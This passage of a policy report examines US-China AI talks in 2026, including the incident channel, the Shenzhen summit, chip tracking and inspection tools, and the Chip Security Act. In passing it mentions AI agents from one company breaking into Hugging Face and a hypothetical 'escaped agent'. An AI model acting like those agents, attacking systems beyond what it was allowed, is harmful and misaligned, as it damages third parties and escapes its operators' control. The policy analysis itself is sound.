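| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
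| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The wording is so similar that officials must have negotiated it together. The most visible difference is that China's version uses the name "AI" throughout, although the leaders reportedly agreed to say "super intelligence".

More important, neither passage mentions model weights, chips, testing or non-state actors, and the two governments can meet an obligation "to exchange views" by talking. The Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, said afterwards that the leaders had also agreed to jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). That would be the closest thing to a non-proliferation commitment so far, but it is missing from the AI item in his own ministry's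 list, which is the seventh of eight.

The governments also disagreed about where the dialogue should lead. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, as writing that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Wang, by contrast, called in October for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua. A rule against publishing dangerous model weights would eventually have to cover developers in other countries, so this disagreement could block a shared regime even if Washington dropped every chip control.

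### What counts as an incident?

The incident channel is the most concrete part of the agreement, but nobody has publicly defined an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that the governments had not said who would staff the channel, what they would have to report or what should happen after an alert. It also cited Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

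Past incidents show how much depends on the definition. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July belonged to one American company and attacked another. Under Bessent's September wording, which covered threats to national security, Washington could have decided that the break-in did not concern Beijing. In November he described a channel for any serious incident involving a country's models, which would probably include the break-in. The breach of the Australian Medicare portal is harder to classify, because OpenAI found no evidence that its model had reached individual patients' records.

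A criminal attack is harder still. If a gang used a downloaded Chinese model, such as Kimi, against an American hospital, Beijing might learn about the attack from the news. A channel for each government to report accidents at its own companies wouldn't help much, so the governments would also have to agree to pass on warnings about criminals.

Thresholds matter because, once a channel exists, silence also has a meaning. Suppose that an AI agent in an American data centre damages a Chinese power grid, and that Beijing initially thinks there is a 30% chance that Washington did it on purpose. Beijing expects Washington to send an alert after 80% of accidents. It also expects a false alert, as a cover story, after 40% of deliberate attacks. With these invented numbers, an alert lowers the chance of a deliberate attack to

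0.3 × 0.4 / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 18%

If no alert comes, the corresponding figures are 0.6 and 0.2, and the chance rises to about 56%. Because the channel exists, the lack of an alert makes Beijing almost twice as suspicious as it was at the start.

But Washington might have been silent because it thought the incident too small to report or didn't know about it. If American companies told their government about only half of their accidents in time, Washington could send alerts after only 40% of accidents, the same share as after attacks. Beijing could then infer nothing from an alert or its absence. An agreed reporting threshold would solve the problem of small incidents, because Beijing would not expect alerts about them. Late reporting, as in the Medicare case, is a matter for each country's own laws.

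Chinese commentators have asked for much of this detail. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, said the November session should settle a shared definition of a major risk, a list of incidents to report, deadlines for reporting them and consequences for a government that failed to report. People involved in the Chinese negotiations had told the account that there was too little time for such specifics in September. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, quoted by Lim and Kok, recommended named contacts and a scheme for classifying incidents. He also made a good case for starting with an alert system, which doesn't require the two governments to trust each other first.

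The two governments do have to answer the phone, however, and the precedents are poor. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, even though telephone lines were in place.

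### November 2026, day by day

In a speech in New York on 10 November about the coming summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said the meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing models before release. He also warned that they "should harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The agenda was American, since China's public summary did not mention testing.

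Two days later the state newspaper China Daily replied in an editorial, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026). It accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China, but concluded that the two countries should talk more. On 13 November trade officials held the first meeting of the new Board of Trade by video.

On Monday 16 November a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman criticised the AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries. She also confirmed that China was still in contact with the United States about a summit, according to EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue* (2026). The US Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access to chips the same day, three days before the leaders were due to meet.

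China condemned the rule on 17 November and threatened countermeasures, but it did not cancel anything. Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

The rule took effect on 19 November, and the two presidents talked for about an hour. Xi asked for coordination against the risks of AI. Trump said AI had harmful elements that needed careful management, but he opposed global rules that could control or stifle it. EconoTimes points out that China's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism. On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin pledged a dialogue on nuclear risks but made no new arms control agreement.

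Bessent reported the most definite result to CNBC on 20 November. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview, he described the rule as covering "major military actions", and then as a ban on launching a "major military operation" without a human. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes all three descriptions.

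The three versions would require very different things. If the rule covers any military decision, it includes defensive guns that fire at incoming missiles automatically because a human would be too slow. If it covers only major operations, a small drone could choose its own targets. A human could also be "involved" by approving a thousand targets in an afternoon without examining any. This agreement is broader and much vaguer than the Lima statement, which concerned one decision that everybody could identify.

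BigGo Finance reported in its headline that the leaders had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. China's account contains none, and the only limit that Bessent described was the one on military decisions. That limit can reasonably be called a guardrail, but it doesn't show that the two governments had agreed on a set of safety rules for AI developers, especially as Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails.

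It is just as hard to tell whether the dialogue's November session took place. Bessent had said in September that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months. By 17 November neither government had announced a separate date. On 24 November *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), an opinion article in the Chinese magazine Caixin, still described the session as planned for that month. No public report of the session had appeared by early December. The governments may have counted the presidents' meeting as the session, which is how The Korea Times had interpreted the American text in September. Or they may have met without announcing it, or missed their deadline.

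China's threatened countermeasures had not appeared by early December either. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### How much did the talks have to survive?

The following table sorts these commitments by what each government announced and what it then did.

| Commitment | Announced | Done by early December 2026 | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons | By both presidents in 2024 | Neither country had to change its policy | How either could show that it complies |
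| AI dialogue | By both governments in September 2026 | One discussion, during trade talks in New York | Whether the November session happened |
| Incident channel | By both governments in September 2026 | The United States proposed an alert system | Who staffs it, what they report and whether it works yet |
| Exchange of testing methods | By Bessent, as something he expected | Nothing public | Whether China agreed |
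| Humans in military decisions | By Bessent after the Shenzhen summit | Nothing public | Which decisions it covers, and whether China reads it the same way |

Since 2023, Washington has both restricted China's access to chips and discussed AI safety with Beijing. This is enough to reject the critics' strongest claim, that it can't do both at the same time. The November rule was a particularly good test because Washington issued it three days before a summit, when Beijing could have cancelled the meeting or dropped AI from the agenda. China also accepted the September agreement without any announced concession on chips.

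Critics also make a weaker claim, that controls will make China unwilling to take more demanding steps, such as reporting where an escaped agent was running or limiting the release of model weights. The agreements reached so far do little to refute this, because willingness to take easy steps doesn't show willingness to take harder ones, and neither government has yet publicly asked the other for anything of the kind.

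Bessent argues that the agreement on military decisions has "nothing to do with competition". He is probably right, because China doesn't give up any advantage over the United States by keeping a human in charge of its missiles. The agreement's survival is therefore weak evidence that the two governments can work together on dangerous AI while export controls are in force. In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Limiting those models would help against criminals too, but it would directly affect competition between the two countries.

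Lee's account of Mythos gives some support to Chris McGuire's theory that China will agree to limits once American models frighten it. Beijing became more interested in a protocol after it saw an American tool it could neither match nor use. But Anthropic, a private company, withheld Mythos for safety reasons, so China's alarm is not evidence that tighter chip controls would have the same effect. The alarm also led only to an agreement to talk, which is far short of the serious limits McGuire has in mind.

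### Other reasons to keep talking

The talks may have survived the chip rules for reasons unrelated to AI, most obviously trade. At the September summit the two governments also agreed to lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. China planned to buy at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in each of the next two years, and the United States wanted rare earth shipments to recover. The tariff deal was unfinished and the trade truce was due to end on 10 January 2027, so neither government wanted a public quarrel in November. This explanation implies that the AI dialogue will stop if the trade talks do.

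The presidents also appear to get on well. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Their rapport can bring officials to talks that their ministries would rather avoid, but it is a poor foundation for a safety regime, which would have to outlast both presidencies. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts already saw changing politics in Washington as a threat to the détente.

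Xi also had reason to be patient in November because he was hosting the leaders of the Pacific economies, and a cancelled meeting with Trump would have spoiled the summit. Trump, who had just lost ground in the midterm elections, stood to gain from a friendly meeting that might sell more soybeans. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both governments might want to start with something easy.

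Both governments may also have agreed to talk because they are worried about AI. The Hugging Face break-in and Mythos both preceded the September agreement, and Bessent mentioned uncontrolled agents and non-state actors as shared dangers. This explanation is compatible with the others. Trade, personal relations and fear of AI all gave the governments reasons to talk in the autumn of 2026, so we can't separate their effects using the public record. If the trade truce collapsed and the governments raised tariffs on each other, but technical officials kept working on the incident channel, fear of AI would be the best explanation left.

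Drug policy is a better guide to cooperation against criminals that demands a lot of the two governments. In August 2022, China suspended its work with the United States against drug trafficking because the speaker of the House had visited Taiwan. It agreed to resume in November 2023, when the Commerce Department took a Chinese police forensics institute off the Entity List. In the trade deal of November 2025, China again promised to stop the chemicals used to make fentanyl from reaching the United States, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). Washington halved a tariff it had imposed over fentanyl. By September 2026, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had reported that police from the two countries had recently solved several cases together and arrested dozens of suspects.

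China resumed this work while the chip controls were in force, so the controls did not prevent practical cooperation against non-state actors. But the police were enforcing drug laws that both countries already had, and China twice got something specific in return, including the removal of an export restriction. In the AI dialogue, the two governments have no agreed list of offences, and Washington has not publicly offered China anything for its help.

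## Can the same chip tracking and inspection serve both aims?

If the United States and China ever agree on rules about chips, each will want to check what the other tells it. Engineers have proposed tools for this, from lists of serial numbers to chips that stop working without a permit. Most of these tools could be used to find a Chinese company's chips as easily as a criminal group's, which makes them hard for China to accept.

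### How the tools work

The simplest tool is a register of who owns each chip. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique number, and every owner reports when they sell, move or scrap the chip. The number has to be stored inside the chip, because smugglers can replace a label. But the register depends on honest reports, and someone selling chips illegally won't report the sale.

Location verification tests whether a chip is at its registered location. Satellite positioning is a poor way to do this because the signals rarely get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, finds it more promising to time a signal's trip to the chip and back.

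A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer built in, which shows that the reply came from that chip, and sends it back. If the round trip takes time *t* and the signal travels at speed *v*, the chip can be no further away than

*d* = *v* × *t* / 2

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a signal takes 2 milliseconds to reach the chip and return, it spent at most 1 millisecond going each way, so the chip is within about 200 kilometres. A stricter calculation uses the speed of light in a vacuum, which nothing can exceed, and gives 300 kilometres.

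This is only an upper limit. Cables bend and network equipment adds delay, so the chip is usually closer, and a slow reply doesn't prove that it is far away. But a loose limit is often enough. Kuala Lumpur is about 1,900 kilometres from the Chinese island of Hainan, so if a chip replies to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur within 12 milliseconds, it can't be in Hainan, even on the stricter calculation. But Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a chip that replies to a landmark there in 2 milliseconds could be in either Vietnam or China.

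Remote attestation lets a distant computer check the state of a chip. When the chip starts up, it confirms that its firmware (built-in software) carries the manufacturer's signature, then signs a report on its own condition and sends it to the distant computer. Google already uses such a system to confirm that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, according to CNAS (2024). In future, a developer might use attestation to prove that it had run a particular safety test or stayed below a limit on training compute, without revealing the model.

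Periodic licensing goes further, because an authority can stop a chip from working by not renewing its digital permit when it expires. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a design from the research organisation RAND in which a chip without a valid permit drops to 1% of its normal performance. Another design spreads thousands of small switches across the chip. Ten thousand switches of 40,000 transistors each would use only 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 per switch may be too few once designers add protection against interference.

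Owners could tamper with any tool that relies on the chip, because they have the chip in their own building. Ansari argues that designers should aim to make tampering detectable rather than impossible. Ordinary protections can make cheating cost a company more than compliance. A government with a specialised laboratory could probably defeat the protections on a few chips, but doing this to thousands would be very expensive, and inspectors might later find the damage. Ansari is more worried that a government could compromise a whole production run by interfering with the chip's design or manufacture.

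Inspectors can also visit data centres and compare a sample of the chips with the register. If a site declares 10,000 chips and 200 are missing, inspectors who ask to see 150 chips chosen at random from the register have about a 95% chance of picking at least one missing chip. If only 64 are missing, the number that Moonshot recommends for running Kimi K3, the chance falls to 62%. Inspectors would need to check about 460 chips to bring it back to 95%. Inspection is therefore better at finding large diversions to a company or an army than small thefts by a gang. It also can't find chips at undeclared sites.

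### What is ready

Ansari rated 20 hardware tools by how close they are to use. The ratings that matter most here are these:

| Tool | Ready now, or soon with ordinary engineering | Needs research, or is still speculative |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership records | Analysis of customs data now; a chip register soon | Chip identities based on tiny physical differences |
| Location verification | Software that measures delay, soon | Versions built into hardware with strong protection against tampering |
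| Remote attestation | Systems based on existing commercial chips, soon | Systems that could withstand a government with physical access to the chips |
| Periodic licensing | None | Permits and off-switches in the chip; joint approval of training runs by several governments |
| Inspection | Visits to data centres now | The most demanding audits, with continuous monitoring to detect deception |

Location verification looks cheap. Ansari cites an estimate of less than $1 million over several years, using several dozen landmarks. Transformer reports a higher estimate from IAPS of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the higher figure is small compared with the $160 million of chips in a smuggling case that American prosecutors announced in December 2025.

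Attestation is already in commercial use, but Ansari reports that existing systems for AI chips did not yet cover jobs shared between several chips. Developers train leading models on hundreds or thousands of chips, so a rule about what a whole training run contained would need better technology than a rule about where a chip is.

Ansari's main conclusion is that the tools an international treaty would need most are the least mature. They include ways to count calculations on the chip and to prove how a developer trained a model. Inspection, which Ansari also considers central to a treaty, is an exception because it is ready now. The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, so secret projects may be further ahead.

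On-chip tools might take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely. If work had started when Ansari published the paper in April 2026, they would come into wide use between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari expects the few countries that now make advanced chips to lose their power to impose such features between 2032 and 2036, so there is little time to spare. This deadline matters less for an agreement with China, which could order its own chipmakers to add the features.

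The taxonomy is less helpful for judging whether two rivals would accept a tool. Ansari lists export controls among the tools best suited to bilateral agreements, and calls the American controls on China a unilateral version of such an agreement. But China has not agreed to those controls, so a tool can work very well for denying it chips and still be useless for an agreement with it.

### Stolen chips and smuggled chips

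If a gang stole a rack of Nvidia chips from a data centre in Malaysia and set it up elsewhere, a location check would show that the chips had moved. The Malaysian owner, the American manufacturer, Washington and Beijing would probably all want them back. If the Malaysian company instead secretly sold the rack to a software developer in Hangzhou, the check would give the same result, but only Washington would object. Beijing may regard the developer as an honest customer who got around an unfair foreign rule.

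The two cases differ in who complains. If officials searched for a chip only after its owner reported it stolen, the tracking system would help against gangs but do little to enforce export controls. If they investigated every unexplained move, it would help with both, and Beijing would have good reason to keep the system out of China.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes another benefit of location verification: chip owners could use it to prove that they had not passed their chips to anyone on a restricted list. That is attractive to a Malaysian company that wants more chips, but less so to Chinese companies, because many of them are on the list.

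### Nvidia and the H20

China was already showing suspicion of these tools in the summer of 2025. Washington had just allowed Nvidia to resume selling its H20 chip to China. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors (hidden ways into a device) in the H20. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' demands for tracking features in exported chips, but published no evidence that the H20 had a backdoor.

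Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors and no "kill switches" for turning them off remotely, and argued that both were bad ideas. Transformer points out that measuring signal delay requires neither.

That is correct, but Chinese officials also had to consider what might be added later. Reuters reported in 2025 that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, wanted rules to track chips and to stop unlicensed ones from starting up. A compute security expert told Transformer that Nvidia's processors already contained the key needed for location tracking. If an American company can add a location check to a chip through a firmware update, a Chinese buyer may reasonably ask what else a later update could add.

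Reports of physical trackers made this worse. According to a report that I-Connect007 republished, five people in the AI server supply chain described trackers in shipments of Dell and Super Micro servers, usually hidden in the packaging. Nvidia said it did not put secret tracking devices in its products. That could be true, since someone else could have added them after the chips left Nvidia. On 17 August, the Chinese state media outlet CGTN mentioned the reported trackers in *Will your next chip come with a tracker?* (2025), an article against the American tracking bill.

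Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and a security warning about the H20 was a convenient way to encourage that. The dispute therefore doesn't show how much Chinese officials feared a backdoor, but Nvidia's assurances didn't satisfy them, and a future tracking system would face the same doubts.

### The Chip Security Act

The bill that worried China was the *Chip Security Act*, which senators and representatives introduced in May 2025. The original House version gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. It let the department keep a record of each exported chip's location and user, and it required a study of further tools, including "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips.

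*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that a draft of the bill excluded consumer hardware and barred features that would disable a chip without due process. These limits protect American companies and probably reassure buyers in allied countries. But a Chinese company would have to seek due process from the US government, which is trying to keep the chip from it.

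In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a softer version by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the new text, which allows a year instead of 180 days and lets the Commerce Department choose between several methods, including signal checks and periodic audits. The department may keep a record of chips and users, but doesn't have to. Rehman objects that regularly scheduled audits give owners time to prepare, and recommends the surprise visits that nuclear inspectors use.

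The chip industry opposed the bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him in private technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not put this in writing or comment on his account.

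On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote on it that week.

The bill's supporters say openly that it is aimed at China. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March, the chairman, Brian Mast, said the United States needed confidence that its chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military", and he called the bill part of "winning the AI Arms Race", according to the committee's announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). None of the three congressmen quoted in the announcement mentioned terrorists or criminals. If American diplomats later offered China the same system as protection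 against terrorists, Chinese officials could respond by quoting Mast.

### What would both governments need to know?

Beijing would want to know who holds the chips' cryptographic keys. The most important is the key that signs firmware, because its holder can change what the chip does. Nvidia holds this key for its own chips, and the US government can give Nvidia orders. The two governments could require that both approve any change to the firmware that handles location checks or attestation. The chipmaker could also publish that part of the code so that Chinese engineers could look for hidden functions. Both steps would slow ordinary security fixes.

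The governments would also have to agree on who sees the data. A location check can reveal only a chip's rough distance from a landmark, and nothing about the work on the chip. The landmark's operator could report only whether the chip was inside an agreed area. China could run the landmarks on its own territory and keep the measurements, but then Washington would have to trust the Chinese operator, much as China would have to trust an American one.

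The Chip Security Act applies only to chips that leave the United States. That scope suits export controls, but criminals can also steal or rent chips inside the country. A tracking and inspection system that left out American data centres would miss about three-quarters of the large-scale AI computing performance that researchers have located, and would look one-sided to the Chinese government. Including them would be difficult for the US government because some of those data centres do work for the American military.

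Chinese-made chips raise the same difficulty in reverse. China is very unlikely to let an American company put secret keys in Huawei's AI chips, so Huawei would have to build in its own. Washington would then worry about Chinese backdoors in the tracking system. Many older chips lack the necessary features, so the two governments would have to rely on registers and visits to track them.

### Three ways to run the system

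The United States could run the system alone, the two countries could run separate systems and exchange summaries, or both could admit inspectors from a neutral body.

| | US-run system | Two national systems | Neutral inspectorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the details | American officials and chipmakers | Each government sees its own | Inspectors see both countries' records |
| What the other country learns | Nothing, unless Washington tells it | Totals, thefts and serious incidents | Whether the inspectors found a violation |
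| Chinese-made chips | Left out | Included, on Beijing's word | Included, and inspectors can count them |
| Main danger | Washington uses the data against Chinese buyers | Either government sends false totals | Leaks, or a government that blocks visits |
| How soon | Soonest, because Congress may require it | Fairly soon, with registers and existing hardware | Probably years, because it needs an agreement and trained staff |

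An American system could start first and would help catch smugglers. It might also recover some chips from criminals outside China. But it would give Beijing no reason to add its own chips, so it could not become a shared regime without major changes.

China would risk much less if each country ran its own system and they exchanged only summaries. In the earlier calculation, with invented numbers, a shared chip register gave China a net benefit of 2 and a possible loss of 16, so China would accept it only if the chance of American misuse was below 12.5%. Suppose that exchanging summaries instead cut the possible loss to 4. If the benefit stayed the same, China could accept a chance of up to 50%. Summaries would be less useful than the full register, but even if the net benefit fell to 1, the limit would be 25%, still twice as high as before.

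Even summaries reveal something about smuggling, and the easier a summary is to check, the more it reveals. If China reported how many Nvidia chips it had, American officials could subtract the number Nvidia had legally sold there and estimate how many had been smuggled in. China could avoid this by reporting only its total compute, but then the United States could not check the figure against Nvidia's sales records.

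Neutral inspectors could confirm that a Chinese data centre had all the chips on its list without telling Washington where those chips came from. The International Atomic Energy Agency is an imperfect model. As Ansari notes, it works with the consent of its members and cannot turn off a nuclear plant remotely. An AI inspectorate without an off-switch would be weaker, but both governments would find it easier to let in. The two governments would still have to agree on who employed the inspectors and what would happen if either refused a visit.

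### Which tools could serve both aims

Periodic licensing is the hardest tool to share. If American officials controlled the permits, they could slow Chinese data centres whenever the two countries quarrelled. If both governments had to approve every renewal, each could shut down the other's machines by refusing. Licensing is also weak against criminals who rent compute, because they would be using chips with valid permits. It is therefore mainly a tool for export controls, and it has not yet been proven to work.

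Location verification could serve both aims in countries such as Malaysia, where the local government has its own reasons to stop theft and smuggling. China would probably accept it on its own territory only if China ran the system, or if officials abroad could search only for chips that an owner had reported stolen. A system limited to stolen chips could still be useful to both governments, but it would do almost nothing to enforce American controls on China.

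Attestation is easier to separate from export controls. A Chinese developer could prove that it had run an agreed safety test without revealing where its chips were, as long as the report left out the chips' identities. Simple versions might be possible soon, though proving claims about a whole training run will take longer. Registers and inspections are the best candidates for shared control, because they work with any manufacturer's chips and need little new technology. They would also help counter large diversions by companies, which matter for both policies.

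None of these tools would do much to stop a small group that downloads an open-weight model and rents the chips to run it, because the chips would be in the right place, with the right owner and no sign of tampering. Records of who rents compute would help more. Ansari rates cloud companies' billing records as usable now and identity checks on their customers as possible soon. The United States and China could each require these checks at home without telling the other where its chips are.

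## How could the two policies be arranged to work together?

Even with good tracking tools, the United States and China would have to decide what to talk about, whom to send and whether to discuss chips and safety together. Some specialists want to keep export controls out of safety talks. Others would change the controls, offer chips as a reward for good safeguards, or bring in more countries. A hypothetical emergency makes these plans easier to compare.

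### A stolen model in Indonesia

Suppose a criminal gang steals the weights of an unreleased American model that is very good at hacking. Three days later someone breaks into a Chinese bank, and the bank's engineers trace the attack to a data centre in Indonesia, where the gang is renting Nvidia chips under a false name. The data centre also supplies a Chinese AI company with so much compute that the operator needs an American licence under the November 2026 rule, but the operator has never applied for one.

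Nobody involved has all the information. The American developer knows what the model can do and that someone has stolen it. The bank knows where the attack came from. The operator has the gang's payment records, and the Indonesian police can seize the machines. So the developer has to tell Washington about the theft, Washington has to warn Beijing, and Beijing has to pass on the address of the servers. One of the two governments then has to ask Jakarta for help, and the operator has to share its records.

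They would need to be quick. If the weights take up one terabyte and the data centre has a connection of 10 gigabits a second, the gang can send a complete copy elsewhere in about 13 minutes. A seizure the next day would probably be too late to contain the model, but a warning about the software flaws it exploits could still help banks and hospitals fix them.

Export controls would slow all this down. The operator would hesitate to call the police, because officers who came for the gang's machines might also find the Chinese company's. The Chinese company might notice strange traffic but not report it, to avoid explaining what it was doing there. The American developer's lawyers might want to consult BIS before sending technical details to Chinese officials, especially after the June 2026 order that cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models.

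### Technical talks with chips off the table

After the Beijing summit in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices for keeping AI models from non-state actors. MacCarthy and Schonander, who quote him, want specialists from both governments to meet regularly and compare how they test models and reduce the risks they find. The specialists would discuss hacking, weapons of mass destruction, and unreliable models that could damage critical infrastructure, for instance by writing defective code.

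Neither government would make a promise in return for the other's. Any joint statement would resemble the one Biden and Xi made in Lima about nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of that announcement, because each had its own reasons for the policy.

Washington would have to stop using the talks to hold back Chinese models. The specialists could work on making open-weight models more secure, but American officials could not press China to stop publishing them. China would have to send people who understand the technology, rather than mainly diplomats, as it did in Geneva in 2024.

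In the Indonesian case, the specialists would already know each other. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that both sides might commit to contacting each other between meetings when something urgent happens, so Washington could warn Beijing within hours. But if Beijing replied with the address of the gang's servers, it would also reveal the address of the Chinese company's servers, because they are the same. Even with export controls off the agenda, the reply would contain information about chips, and nothing in the plan would stop an American official from passing it to BIS.

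### Safety in parallel

Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, has a similar plan but expects the most important decisions to happen inside each country. Each government would adopt the safeguards its own security required, whatever the other did, an approach Sheehan (2026) calls "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. Talks would help both countries get better at safety and show each government that the other was not ignoring it. Otherwise, leaders might assume the other side was ignoring safety and use that as an excuse to neglect it themselves.

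The United States could share ways to test models for dangerous abilities, and China could explain how it runs mandatory registration and testing of models without greatly slowing its companies down. Sheehan would accept making a rival's models slightly more capable if the gain in safety was much larger. His example is a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. Nobody can measure either quantity that precisely, but officials can use the example as a rough standard for choosing what to share.

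Sheehan does not expect the two sides to trust each other, but he thinks experts can usually tell from a long discussion whether their counterparts have thought hard about a risk, even if they can't be sure anyone will act on it. If Chinese officials only want to trade cooperation on safety for access to chips, he thinks the Americans should walk away.

Parallel rules would help at the start of the Indonesian emergency. Even without an agreement between the two countries, American law could require the developer to report the theft at once, and Chinese law could require the same of the bank. But neither law would apply to an Indonesian operator who wanted to keep quiet. Sheehan seems aware of the problem. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), he said at a Brookings Institution event in October 2026 that he hoped the next talks would produce a way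 to communicate about fast-moving incidents that cross borders.

At the same event, Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed "selective sharing", in which the governments would begin by sharing limited information about incidents, some of it already public. Washington could confirm the theft and describe how the model attacks. Beijing could identify the gang's machines without mentioning the company that rents the neighbouring machines. That would be enough for the Indonesian police to act on, although they could still find the company themselves.

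A plan that relies on the two countries learning about each other can also look like spying. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, formerly the senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing, as saying that without talks the United States would lose its ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them. This argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it would give a Chinese official who read it good reason to say as little as possible.

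### Sharing nothing that helps China compete

Safety research can weaken the export controls, because many techniques that make models safer also make them more useful. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives several examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. This works equally well whether the raters prefer democratic values or Communist Party ideology. A test of hacking ability can become a training exercise for hackers. Research into how models work internally has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which would especially help Chinese developers who are short of chips.

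RAND therefore suggests sticking to less technical subjects, such as:

- methods for managing risk;
- definitions of the "red lines" at which a model becomes a serious concern;
- lessons from setting up and running a safety institute;
- rules for reporting incidents.

The United States might learn more from China about incident reporting than it could teach. When RAND published its advice in January 2025, all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting.

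RAND cites as a precedent the permissive action link, a lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The United States shared the technology with the Soviet Union because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have endangered Americans too. It did not share it with Pakistan, partly because officials feared that better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons closer to readiness. RAND adds that cooperation with the Soviet Union was easier because American and Soviet experts already knew each other, while a lack of earlier contact hindered cooperation with Pakistan and China. This is a reason for the United States and China to start talking before they have anything important to share.

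Both governments could easily adopt RAND's plan, but it would rule out much of the exchange of testing methods that Sheehan, MacCarthy and Schonander want and that Bessent said in November he expected. RAND admits that Chinese researchers would probably eventually discover most of the same techniques, but it thinks a lead of a few months could still matter, particularly if progress speeds up.

In the Indonesian case, if there were an agreed form for reporting incidents, officials would know whom to call and what to include. The most valuable information Washington could send is a list of the flaws that the stolen model exploits, but the same list would help Chinese government hackers break into unrepaired American systems. Washington could give it to software makers first and to Beijing once the repairs were ready. This would be prudent, but Chinese banks might spend days or weeks under attack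 in the meantime.

### Controls on armies and smugglers only

Technical talks would leave the export controls as they are. Washington could also narrow the controls to cover the Chinese military and the smugglers who supply it, while letting ordinary Chinese companies buy or rent chips. Parts of such a policy already exist. The January 2026 rules for Nvidia's H200 let approved Chinese customers buy chips if they screen their own users.

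A chip register would help enforce narrower controls. Belfield would make the last recorded holder responsible for any chips that disappeared. He thinks a basic register could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

The United States would have to stop trying to hold back China's AI industry as a whole. Chinese companies would have to open their records to auditors, and Beijing would have to let American officials visit buyers of controlled goods. China could probably accept the principle of restricting sales to another country's military, since it bans dual-use exports to the American military.

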